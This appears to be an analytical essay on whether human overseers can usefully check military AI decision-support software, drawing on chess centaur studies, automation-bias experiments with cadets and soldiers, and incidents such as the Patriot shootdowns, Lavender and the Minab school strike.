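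Developers could instead look for software that misses different things than people do. *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff 2024) gives the example of a roadside bomb detector. The easiest way to get a high score is to train it on badly hidden bombs, which soldiers would notice anyway. A detector that finds fewer bombs, but only ones that soldiers miss, would help them more. This is good advice for building an assistant, but it does not help an overseer whose software is already better at finding both kinds of bomb.

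### The chess example

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2018 note uses the amateurs' victory in the 2005 chess tournament to warn against reading too much into machine victories, such as a computer's 1997 defeat of grandmaster Garry Kasparov. It quotes Kasparov's conclusion that a weak human with a machine and a better process beat a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and a worse process. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) uses the same example to argue for human-machine teams in military wargames.

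The example was a fair one for its time. Eight of these "freestyle" tournaments took place between 2005 and 2008, and *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that teams of humans and machines, known as centaurs, consistently came first, although the programs were already stronger than any human. Even then, the advantage depended on the measure. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 centaur performances with about as many by computers, using a later program as the judge. Centaurs produced 85 of the best 100 performances as ranked by how often they chose the judge's preferred move, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'.

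Chess programs have improved enormously since 2008, and Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulation to test whether a human still adds anything. They paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur players, with Leela, which learned by playing against itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a third program acted as manager and picked one of their moves. When the partners were of similar strength, Maia alone scored 0.40 against a common opponent and Leela 0.35, counting a draw as half a win. A manager trained only on which partner to trust in which position raised the team's score to 0.54. Chess expertise in the manager helped less. With a manager engine that would have scored 0.94 on its own, the team scored no more than 0.50.

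As Shoresh and Loewenstein replaced Leela with stronger versions, the benefit shrank, and in the most unequal teams neither kind of manager helped. A manager that could play out both moves against the actual opponent before choosing still improved the team considerably. The weaker player was still sometimes right when the stronger one was wrong, but the ordinary managers could not tell when. The major has the same problem, because there is no way to play out both river crossings against the real enemy.

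No human took part in these games, and there is little evidence from people playing with modern engines. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, a grandmaster using the older engine Rybka against the stronger Stockfish describes panicking after a mistake, then blindly following Rybka's top suggestion and losing a pawn. Because the grandmaster was paired with the weaker engine, the game can't show whether they would have improved Stockfish's play. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, describes the history of centaurs as a shift from playing alongside engines to directing increasingly autonomous ones, and considers it neither a simple success nor a simple failure.

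Chess may also understate what a person can add in war. Both players see the whole board, so a human has no information about the position that the engine lacks. The rules fix the aim, whereas a commander may reject an excellent plan because it would kill too many people. The 2005 tournament is poor evidence that people can improve the decisions of much stronger software, but the later dominance of engines does not prove that they can't on a battlefield, where a person may know a fact that the software doesn't have.

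### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s. A formula predicts very reliably whether a man will go to the cinema on a given evening. Someone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, even if the formula is better at predicting cinema visits in general.

This is the best reply to the arithmetic above, and the two are consistent. The ratio h/f measures the strength of the evidence behind a veto. To overrule software that is right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no question, an overseer needs evidence at least 19 times as likely to turn up when the software is wrong as when it is right. A radio call from an engineer who has just watched the eastern bank collapse easily exceeds that threshold, while the major's feeling that the western road is better falls far short of it.

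The fact must also be new to the software. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that people who combined the evidence perfectly would always add something to the machine, however capable it became. But if they overlook how much of their information the machine has already used, then beyond a certain level of ability the machine does better alone than the human does with its help. If the major rejects the plan because of a report of enemy armour in the east that the software has already taken into account, the major is counting that report twice.

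To use a broken-leg fact properly, then, the major has to know what information the software has, which is much easier than judging the plan. A list of the reports behind the recommendation, with the time of the latest one, would show whether the engineer's call is among them.

Restraint is the harder requirement, because people who look for exceptions find too many. An overseer who rejects a recommendation only after naming a specific fact that the software lacks might catch just 20% of the wrong recommendations but reject only 0.5% of the right ones, a ratio of 40. That would raise the accuracy of decisions from 95% to about 95.5%. The gain is small, but the earlier overseer made the same software's decisions much worse despite catching three times as many mistakes.

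Arguments for human control in war often rely on a broader kind of knowledge. Ryseff concedes that badly designed teams can do worse than the AI alone, but argues that war is full of tacit knowledge and context that no dataset will fully capture. Software may find an enemy battalion in a photograph, he writes, without understanding why it is there or what its commander intends. He may be right, but a general sense of context is a risky basis for a veto. Operators can use it to justify an override in any case, which raises the false alarm rate. It becomes a useful basis for a veto when it yields something specific, such as knowing that this enemy commander always leaves a decoy battalion in view.

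It is often best to give such a fact to the software. If the major enters the collapse of the eastern bank and asks for a new plan, the software writes the replacement, which avoids the losses that come from leaving it to a weaker planner. The veto is still needed when the software cannot take in the fact, or when the drones will run out of fuel before the software can plan again.

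## Automation bias and algorithm aversion in military experiments

Whether a human veto improves a more competent machine's decisions depends on how people treat the machine's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine too much, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its advice when following it would be better. Researchers have recently tested soldiers, officer cadets and members of the public for both, using simulated military decisions. The military subjects followed machines less readily than many critics of military AI had feared. This is only mildly reassuring, because none of the experiments established that the machine was better at the task than the people it advised.

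### Errors of commission and omission

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the standard definition of automation bias, in which people make two kinds of error because they use the machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information. They make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

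Suppose the software recommends a plan that sends vehicles over the eastern crossing, where a patrol has reported that the ground is too soft for them. The major makes an error of commission by reading the report and approving the plan anyway because the software recommends it. It is an error of omission if the plan doesn't mention mines and the major never asks about them.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* studied people using software that warns clinicians about dangerous prescriptions. They missed mistakes that the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, though, so switching the software off would not have solved the problem.

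Both automation bias and algorithm aversion have cost lives in war. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) cite two accidents in 2003 in which the American Patriot air-defence system misidentified aircraft and three people died. They blame a cascade of human and machine failures, including an organisational habit of relying on the automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgment.

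Reliable machines seem to make people less watchful. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed earlier experiments and found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied between high and low. Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. They may be right, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of average accuracy, because automation of varying accuracy is less accurate on average and also fails often enough to remind people that it can.

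Automation bias can increase without causing more bad decisions if the software also improves. Suppose an overseer catches 60% of the mistakes of software that is right 95% of the time. In 1,000 recommendations the software makes 50 mistakes, and 20 get through. Software that is right 98% of the time makes only 20 mistakes, so an overseer who had stopped checking would also let 20 through. But the bias becomes dangerous when conditions change. If the brigade moves into a town where the same software is right only 80% of the time, an overseer who has stopped checking lets through 200 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, while one who still caught 60% would let through 80.

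Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically diagnosis, when the advice was hard to verify. This challenged the usual view that the bias comes from doing several tasks at once. Few of the studies they reviewed had tested the bias statistically against a control group, so its size is uncertain. Still, a plan for a river crossing is much harder to verify than most of what researchers have shown to military subjects.

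### Friendly and enemy aircraft

The largest of the military experiments had 9,000 subjects, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn asked members of the public to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. Each person had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds. In each real round, they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a picture in which some identifying features were partly or completely hidden. In most rounds, the subject then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers told some subjects that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others that it was still in testing.

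People who knew least about AI had a 20% probability of changing an answer after AI advice. The probability was 25% among people with some background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to novices distrusting AI, people with a little knowledge overrating it, and well-informed people coming closer to relying on it appropriately. Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

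But the curve includes both changes from wrong to right and changes from right to wrong, so the fall from 25% to 16% could reflect better judgment or stubbornness. Some other results suggest better judgment. Among people with low practice scores, about half of the changes made on an algorithm's advice were improvements for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% for those with a lot.

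In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice. They used only the five easier rounds, in which subjects could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
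|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed answer to match wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following wrong advice, in rounds where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The two sets of figures for following wrong advice describe the same behaviour. The 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public appear to be shares of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The advice was wrong in about half the rounds, so doubling the figures gives 7.8% and 18% for rounds with wrong advice. These are close to the 8.3% and 18.2% from a regression that covers only those rounds and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and trust in AI. The higher figures measure bias better because they show how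 often people followed wrong advice when they received it. On either measure, the cadets did so less than half as often as the public, although the cadets' result rests on only 20 changed answers.

The figures for aversion are harder to interpret. If the AI was right in about half the rounds, rejecting correct advice in 45% of all rounds means rejecting about 90% of it. That is implausibly high, probably because Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft and then got the same answer from the software had no reason to change it, and so was apparently counted as rejecting correct advice.

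If the cadets got 77% of the easy rounds right before hearing any advice, as they did in the practice rounds, then simple agreement accounts for about 38 of their 44 percentage points, and real rejections for only about 6. For the public, the same calculation removes 26 of 45 points and leaves 19. These corrections are rough and probably too large, because the real rounds were harder than the practice rounds. Even so, the finding that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice looks much weaker, and the cadets may have been less averse to the machine than the public was.

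The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is probably real, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain it, but acknowledge that they can't prove this. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets three years later, and the cadets were volunteers who received a small course bonus. In the regression, which controlled for whether the person was a cadet, neither background in AI nor practice score predicted who would follow wrong advice. If knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, it should have protected well-informed civilians too. Horowitz told Defense One, in *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, so it can't establish the headline's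 claim about training.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they said it was still in testing. For the public, the figures were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference to the cadets. Their response to testing bears directly on the competence gap, because an overseer who can't judge a recommendation should give more weight to an adviser with a better record.

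In the experiment, however, the adviser's test record was fictitious. The researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right, regardless of this record. The advice was right half the time, which is no better than a coin toss on a question with two possible answers. Members of the public, who scored 52% in practice, were about as accurate as this adviser, and the cadets were much more accurate. The study therefore shows that cadets can resist a machine that is worse than they are. Armies need that ability, since software may fail in an unfamiliar theatre, but making good use of a superior machine is a different ability.

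The cadets' scepticism might even become a handicap. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. Doubt does no harm when an AI's advice is no better than chance, but it would do a great deal of harm with a planning tool as good as the best one in the Air Force's DASH trials.

### Approving strikes and opening fire

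The largest experiments on military personnel come from Israel. In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the summary in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They explain in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* that they wanted to learn whether decision-makers would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because of doubts about the AI's limits and who answers for its errors.

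*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that subjects were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, which seems to conflict with press accounts of Israeli operators approving targets in Gaza within seconds, though Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts were probably wrong. Shereshevsky calls the research "a single study with clear limitations".

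One limitation is that subjects' willingness to approve a strike doesn't show whether they were right to approve it. Suppose 60% of the proposed targets are genuine, and subjects, who can't tell good targets from bad, approve 80% of the strikes proposed by officers and 70% of those proposed by the AI. They trust the AI less than they trust the officers, yet they still approve 70% of its wrongful strikes, which many people would call trusting it too much. Comparing two advisers shows which one people prefer but not how much trust either deserves.

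The extra reluctance when many civilians might die could be sound judgment, because a wrongful strike can be much worse than a missed target. But that difference in harm would not explain why subjects were less cautious with human intelligence, unless they had reason to think it more reliable. If the AI and the officers were equally reliable, the subjects' mistake might have been trusting the officers too much.

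An Australian experiment raises another possibility, that people may ignore the machine. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, published in the *Australian Army Journal*, describes how 81 trainee officers operated a simulated remote gun to protect a reconnaissance party. Each watched 12 short clips of a stranger approaching and decided whether to shoot. The rules allowed them to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried labels, either right or wrong, that imitated object-recognition software. Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions.

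*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer account of the same project by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes two rounds of testing. In the first, 54 trainees watched clear footage and made the correct decision 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with wrong ones. The researchers suspected that the footage was so clear that nobody needed the labels, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 trainees. Accuracy was then 69.4% with correct labels, 66.7% with none and, oddly, 72.2% with wrong ones.

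The small sample makes the second result weak evidence that labels have no effect. The 27 people judged 12 clips each, which gave only 108 decisions for each kind of label, so the study could easily have missed an effect of ten percentage points. The trainees also thought the labels mattered more in the blurred footage. In 45.2% of the clips with wrong labels, they said the labels had affected their decision negatively.

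Ignoring the labels was reasonable. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and here too the advice was right only half the time. But the trainees badly needed help with the clips in which the stranger carried an oddly shaped camera instead of a rifle. The researchers' statistical model puts the chance of a correct decision in the clear footage at 94% for a rifle and 32% for the camera, all else being equal, so the trainees usually shot the person with the camera. A reliable label could have prevented many of these mistakes, but nobody has tested whether the trainees would have believed one.

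Studies of attitudes also suggest that soldiers are wary of AI. Lushenko (2024) reports in *Trust but verify* that American service members question the merits of human-machine teaming in a hypothetical war against a near-peer adversary. Their trust depends on a machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. Lushenko (2026) examines in *AI, trust, and the war room* what shapes whether officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges trust AI for strategic decisions. These officers are much closer to high command than cadets are, but their survey answers about trusting AI may differ from what they would do with one minute to decide.

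### Bias when the advice cannot be checked

Kahn and colleagues had a good reason to leave the harder rounds out of their measure of bias. One identifying feature was completely hidden in those rounds, so a subject who accepted wrong advice hadn't necessarily overlooked anything. In the easy rounds, subjects could see the right answer in the picture, so anyone who abandoned that answer because a machine disagreed clearly trusted the machine too much. However, the major's position resembles the harder rounds rather than the easy ones.

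A measure that counts every acceptance of wrong advice as bias is no use for training officers, because it can rank a worse overseer above a better one. Suppose an overseer with no independent information receives 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations from software that is right 95% of the time. The best policy is to accept them all, but that means following all 50 wrong recommendations, which gives a bias rate of 100%, the worst possible score. An overseer who decided each case by tossing a coin would have a bias rate of about 50%, but would also reject about 475 right recommendations.

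A better definition would refer to the evidence available to the overseer. For software this accurate, only evidence that favours the opposite answer by at least 19 to 1 justifies a veto. Automation bias then means accepting the software's answer despite evidence that strong, and algorithm aversion means rejecting it on weaker evidence.

Researchers can't observe the strength of someone's evidence in a single decision, but they can estimate it over many. They could ask subjects for their own answer and their confidence in it before revealing the machine's answer, then look at the cases where the two differ. Suppose subjects who call themselves certain are right in 70% of these disagreements, and subjects who are fairly sure are right in 10%. Certain subjects who give way to the machine are then usually making a mistake, and so are fairly sure subjects who overrule it. (This assumes that both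 kinds of error are equally bad.)

On this definition, automation bias is a pattern across many decisions. An inquiry into one disastrous river crossing could rarely establish it, because a major who accepts a bad plan for good reasons looks the same as one who accepts it out of habit. The exception is when the major failed to check an available fact. If the patrol's report about soft ground lay unread on the desk, the inquiry can identify that failure without judging the plan as a whole.

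### What a test of a superior adviser would need

Survey conditions probably make people look more vigilant than they would be in a headquarters. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors by decision-support software when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. All three conditions may apply to a major on night duty. Surveys also leave out rank. The major may know that the brigade commander already likes the plan, or may have standing orders to trust the software, a danger that Kahn and colleagues themselves raise. But real responsibility for lives could make officers more careful than survey subjects, or more averse to the machine.

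Professional experience may not protect against automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. This is a reason not to assume that experienced officers would do better than cadets.

In a more realistic experiment, researchers would use software that is better than the subjects at the task, tell the subjects its real record, and include the mistakes it makes in practice. If researchers plant errors at random instead, they can't find out whether officers learn to recognise the conditions in which the software is weak, such as fighting in towns.

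Testing how officers handle mistakes by highly accurate software takes many decisions, because the software is rarely wrong. If it is right 97% of the time, about three-quarters of subjects in a ten-round survey would never see a wrong recommendation. To watch each officer deal with ten mistakes, researchers would need about 330 decisions per officer. They could get the same total number of mistakes by giving fewer decisions to more officers, but then nobody would experience the long run of success that seems to make people complacent. Making the advice wrong half the time would produce enough mistakes in far fewer decisions, but the software would no longer be better than the officers, which is the situation the experiment is supposed to study.

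The researchers must know the right answers even though the subjects can't work them out in time. To test identification, they could use old images of aircraft or vehicles that someone has since identified with certainty. To test planning, they would have to simulate both the software's plan and the officer's replacement many times.

They would also need to measure the officers alone, the software alone and the two together. Without a score for the software alone, nobody can tell whether the officers' vetoes improved its decisions. To measure errors of omission, they would need to include some trials with a problem that the software does not flag, and give subjects the chance to act on it. In the West Point experiment, subjects who received no advice couldn't revise their answers.

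The order of events also matters. In the aircraft experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change it. The major sees the software's plan first and may never form an independent view. Researchers could test both orders.

Commanders also decide when to leave a task entirely to the machine, and few studies examine both this decision and how people handle advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) does so in a live trivia competition, where skilled players worked with AI teammates that could answer some questions without them. When one of two AI teammates confirmed a player's wrong answer, players relied too little on good advice in 64.5% of cases. Officers in a headquarters with several AI systems might likewise listen to whichever system agrees with them.

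The US Air Force's DASH trials already have most of what such an experiment requires: trained battle managers, a simulated battle and software that outperforms the managers at planning. The organisers could give the battle managers the best tool's plans, let them reject any they distrusted, and count how many of the rejected plans were sound.

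## How haste, volume and shared data weaken human checks

An overseer who trusts a machine as much as it deserves can still miss its mistakes. The overseer may have too little time for each decision, too many decisions to review, or only the data the machine used to check its recommendations against. These problems can cause even someone who is better at the task than the machine to miss mistakes. They probably explain most of the well-known failures of human checks in war, so those failures are weaker evidence about highly capable machines than people often assume.

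### The arithmetic of review time

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, command and intelligence software from the American company Palantir.

One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break could spend about 86 seconds on each. Ten people could spend about 14 minutes on each, but keeping ten posts filled in eight-hour shifts takes 30 people. These figures are illustrative because the actual staffing is not public.

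The illustration also assumes that people reviewed the targets on the day of the strikes, which is probably wrong for many of them. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes thousands of people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photographs to build huge target lists before a conflict begins. A barracks doesn't move, so someone could have examined it months earlier without time pressure. The 86 seconds is a much more realistic figure for mobile launchers and other targets that appear during the fighting. For a building, the time between the last check and the strike matters more.

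Still, people close to the subject think reviews are too short. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to confirm that a target is legitimate. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

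Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, recommend that people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting process. If a careful review takes half an hour, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work, or 63 people each working an eight-hour shift. Reviewing every target at three stages would take 188 people. That is a lot of trained analysts, but a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can presumably provide them. The first day was also the peak. O'Connor gives a total of 13,000 targets after a month, or roughly 430 a day. Commanders who leave too little time for review could usually assign more staff or slow the tempo.

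They could also divide the time better. A lone reviewer could spend 30 seconds on each of 900 straightforward targets and have almost ten minutes for each of the other 100. But this works only if the reviewer can tell which targets are doubtful. If an old database entry describes a school as a military base, the school will seem straightforward and get only 30 seconds of review.

Striking more targets can cause more wrongful strikes even when nobody hurries. Suppose that 1% of the targets that pass review are wrong. A force that strikes 50 targets a day then makes one wrongful strike every two days, while a force that strikes 1,000 a day makes ten every day. The second force would have to cut its error rate to 0.05% to make no more wrongful strikes than the first. Software that is as accurate as the staff it replaces, but much faster, would therefore increase the number of wrongful strikes.

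Extra staff can't help with some tasks, because the decision takes less time than a person needs to react. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle better than they can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual tells the pilot to "attempt to remain out of the loop" while monitoring closely. This is a sensible approach for catapult launches, which are so alike that engineers can test the computer thoroughly beforehand. Such testing is harder for targeting systems, because targets in a new war vary far more.

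### Checking a machine against its own data

Extra time and staff help only if the reviewers can find information that the system didn't have. Defense One (2026) reports that Maven proposes targets by cross-referencing open sources with military databases such as those of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). A reviewer who looks up a proposed target in the same database will find the same entry.

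Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. The software misread good data in 30 cases and correctly read an outdated database entry in the other 20. A reviewer who compares each proposal with the database catches 18 of the 30 misreadings (60%) and none of the outdated entries. A second, independent reviewer catches about seven more misreadings, and a third about three more. About 22 wrong targets remain, 20 of them from outdated entries. More reviewers of this kind would make almost no difference, but one person with a recent photograph of each site might find most of the 20.

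An outdated database entry that lists a building as a barracks looks the same as a correct one, even if the building became a school five years ago. A reviewer who has only the entry the software used will therefore reject outdated and genuine targets at the same rate. Such a veto improves a yes-or-no decision only if the software is wrong more than half the time. Worse, a commander may take the reviewer's approval as a second confirmation of the target when it rests on the same entry as the first.

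Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Lewis thinks software that copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error. Enemies can also exploit such errors. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists deception among the things that skew the data behind decision-support systems. A good decoy tank can fool both the software and the analyst who checks its answer against the same photograph. A second AI system could be fooled in the same way unless it had other data.

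### Patriot and the Vincennes

Haste and missing information can weaken human checks even when operators have only one aircraft to judge, as the two Patriot accidents of 2003 show. On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. Ten days later a Patriot missile killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

A British military inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the Patriot's crew believed they were under attack. The Tornado did not answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had only limited information about what else was flying nearby. They had about a minute to decide,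 and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

The Patriot made a mistake that an air traffic controller with a full picture of the sky could have corrected. The crew trusted the system too much, but even a sceptical crew would have had little information on which to base a veto. Similar mistakes still happen. New Lines Magazine reports that in December 2024 an American warship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile.

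In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and killed 290 people aboard an Iranian airliner. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported it descending towards them. They had only minutes to decide while also fighting Iranian gunboats. According to O'Connor, later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

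The machine was more competent than the crew who overruled it on the narrow question of whether the aircraft was climbing. Their check failed because, under stress, they didn't use the correct altitude available to them, not because the machine was more competent.

Together, the two cases make it hard to draw a general lesson about how much to trust machines. A crew that learned from the Patriot accidents to distrust its system would be more likely to repeat the mistake of the Vincennes, while learning from the Vincennes to believe its display would make it more likely to shoot down a Tornado. A good communications link to someone outside the battery or the ship, such as an air traffic controller, might have helped in both cases.

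### Lavender

The best-known case of a rushed human check, also among the most disputed, involves Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups, reportedly with an error rate of about 10%. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for the system early in the Gaza war. The magazine's April 2024 account relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that a reviewer might spend 20 seconds on a target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

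The Israeli military denied this. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants, that the software was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Nobody outside the Israeli military has seen the records that could settle the matter.

If the officers' account is correct, a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each name gets through 180 an hour, of which about 18 are mistakes. Checking that the person is a man catches a mistake only if the software has marked a woman. A male police officer or aid worker with the wrong phone would pass even if the reviewer spent 20 minutes confirming that he was a man. The reviewers needed a check that could catch such mistakes, as well as more time.

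Their commanders had set that task. According to the same officers, the army adopted Lavender's lists after a sample check found them about 90% accurate, and it changed the score at which a person counted as a militant depending on how many targets it wanted. They also said commanders accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a single junior militant. The military said it assessed the expected civilian harm for each strike individually. If the officers' account is accurate, commanders knew roughly how often the software was wrong and chose a check that could hardly reduce the number of mistakes.

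One of the officers told the magazine that a human reviewer added nothing except a stamp of approval. That may well have been true of the check described, but it doesn't show that the software was the better judge of who was a militant. An analyst with an hour and a separate source, such as an informant, might have corrected many of its mistakes. By the officers' account, the failure came from the number of errors and civilian deaths that commanders would tolerate. If the military's account is right, the check was done properly and the case isn't evidence of rubber-stamping.

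### Maven and the school in Minab

Strikes on the first day of the Iran war hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

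The American government has said much less. Yeshiva World News' *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. But the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, so everything known about the cause comes from the press and its mostly unnamed sources.

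Most of these sources blame old data. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error on the target list. Yeshiva World News, again citing Bloomberg, reports that American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. It adds that an optional vetting step existed, and that nobody has established whether anyone used it.

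Press accounts differ on AI's role. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. Semafor's sources blame the people who built the target lists for missing subtle changes that AI would probably have noticed. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), and Pentagon officials say Maven doesn't select targets independently. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame.

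These accounts can be reconciled. Maven may have recommended the site because people had failed to update the entry it relied on. A human may then have approved the recommendation after checking the same entry, or without checking anything.

Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to that effect, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is true, the software helped detect the problem and people overrode it, which makes Minab more like the Vincennes than the Patriot accidents. To save the school, an overseer needed to look at a recent picture of a building that had stood in the same place for years, not to reason better than Maven.

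Some of the reports also mention over-reliance on AI, which may have contributed. Staff might have skipped the re-verification because a target in Maven looked finished. Only the unpublished investigation or the system's logs could show whether anyone opened the alerts and what they did next. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence already shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. On that view, having many targets to check would not excuse the failure.

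Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. According to Yeshiva World News, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts determine whether a building is in civilian use. The military has also added more open-source information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. But Maven still can't correct outdated entries in the authoritative databases.

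The added open sources are probably the most valuable of these changes, because they give the software and its overseers information that the old entry lacked. Re-checking the existing intelligence will expose contradictions in it, but not an old mistake that every record repeats. An alert achieves little if busy staff can dismiss it. Suppose Maven flags 100 of 1,000 targets and each flagged target takes half an hour to review. Seven people could review them all in a shift, so it would be practical for the military to block every flagged strike until a named person had confirmed the target from a recent source.

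### The false report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report falsely warned that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 2026).

According to Schuler's account of the CNN story, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One of CNN's four unnamed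 sources said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

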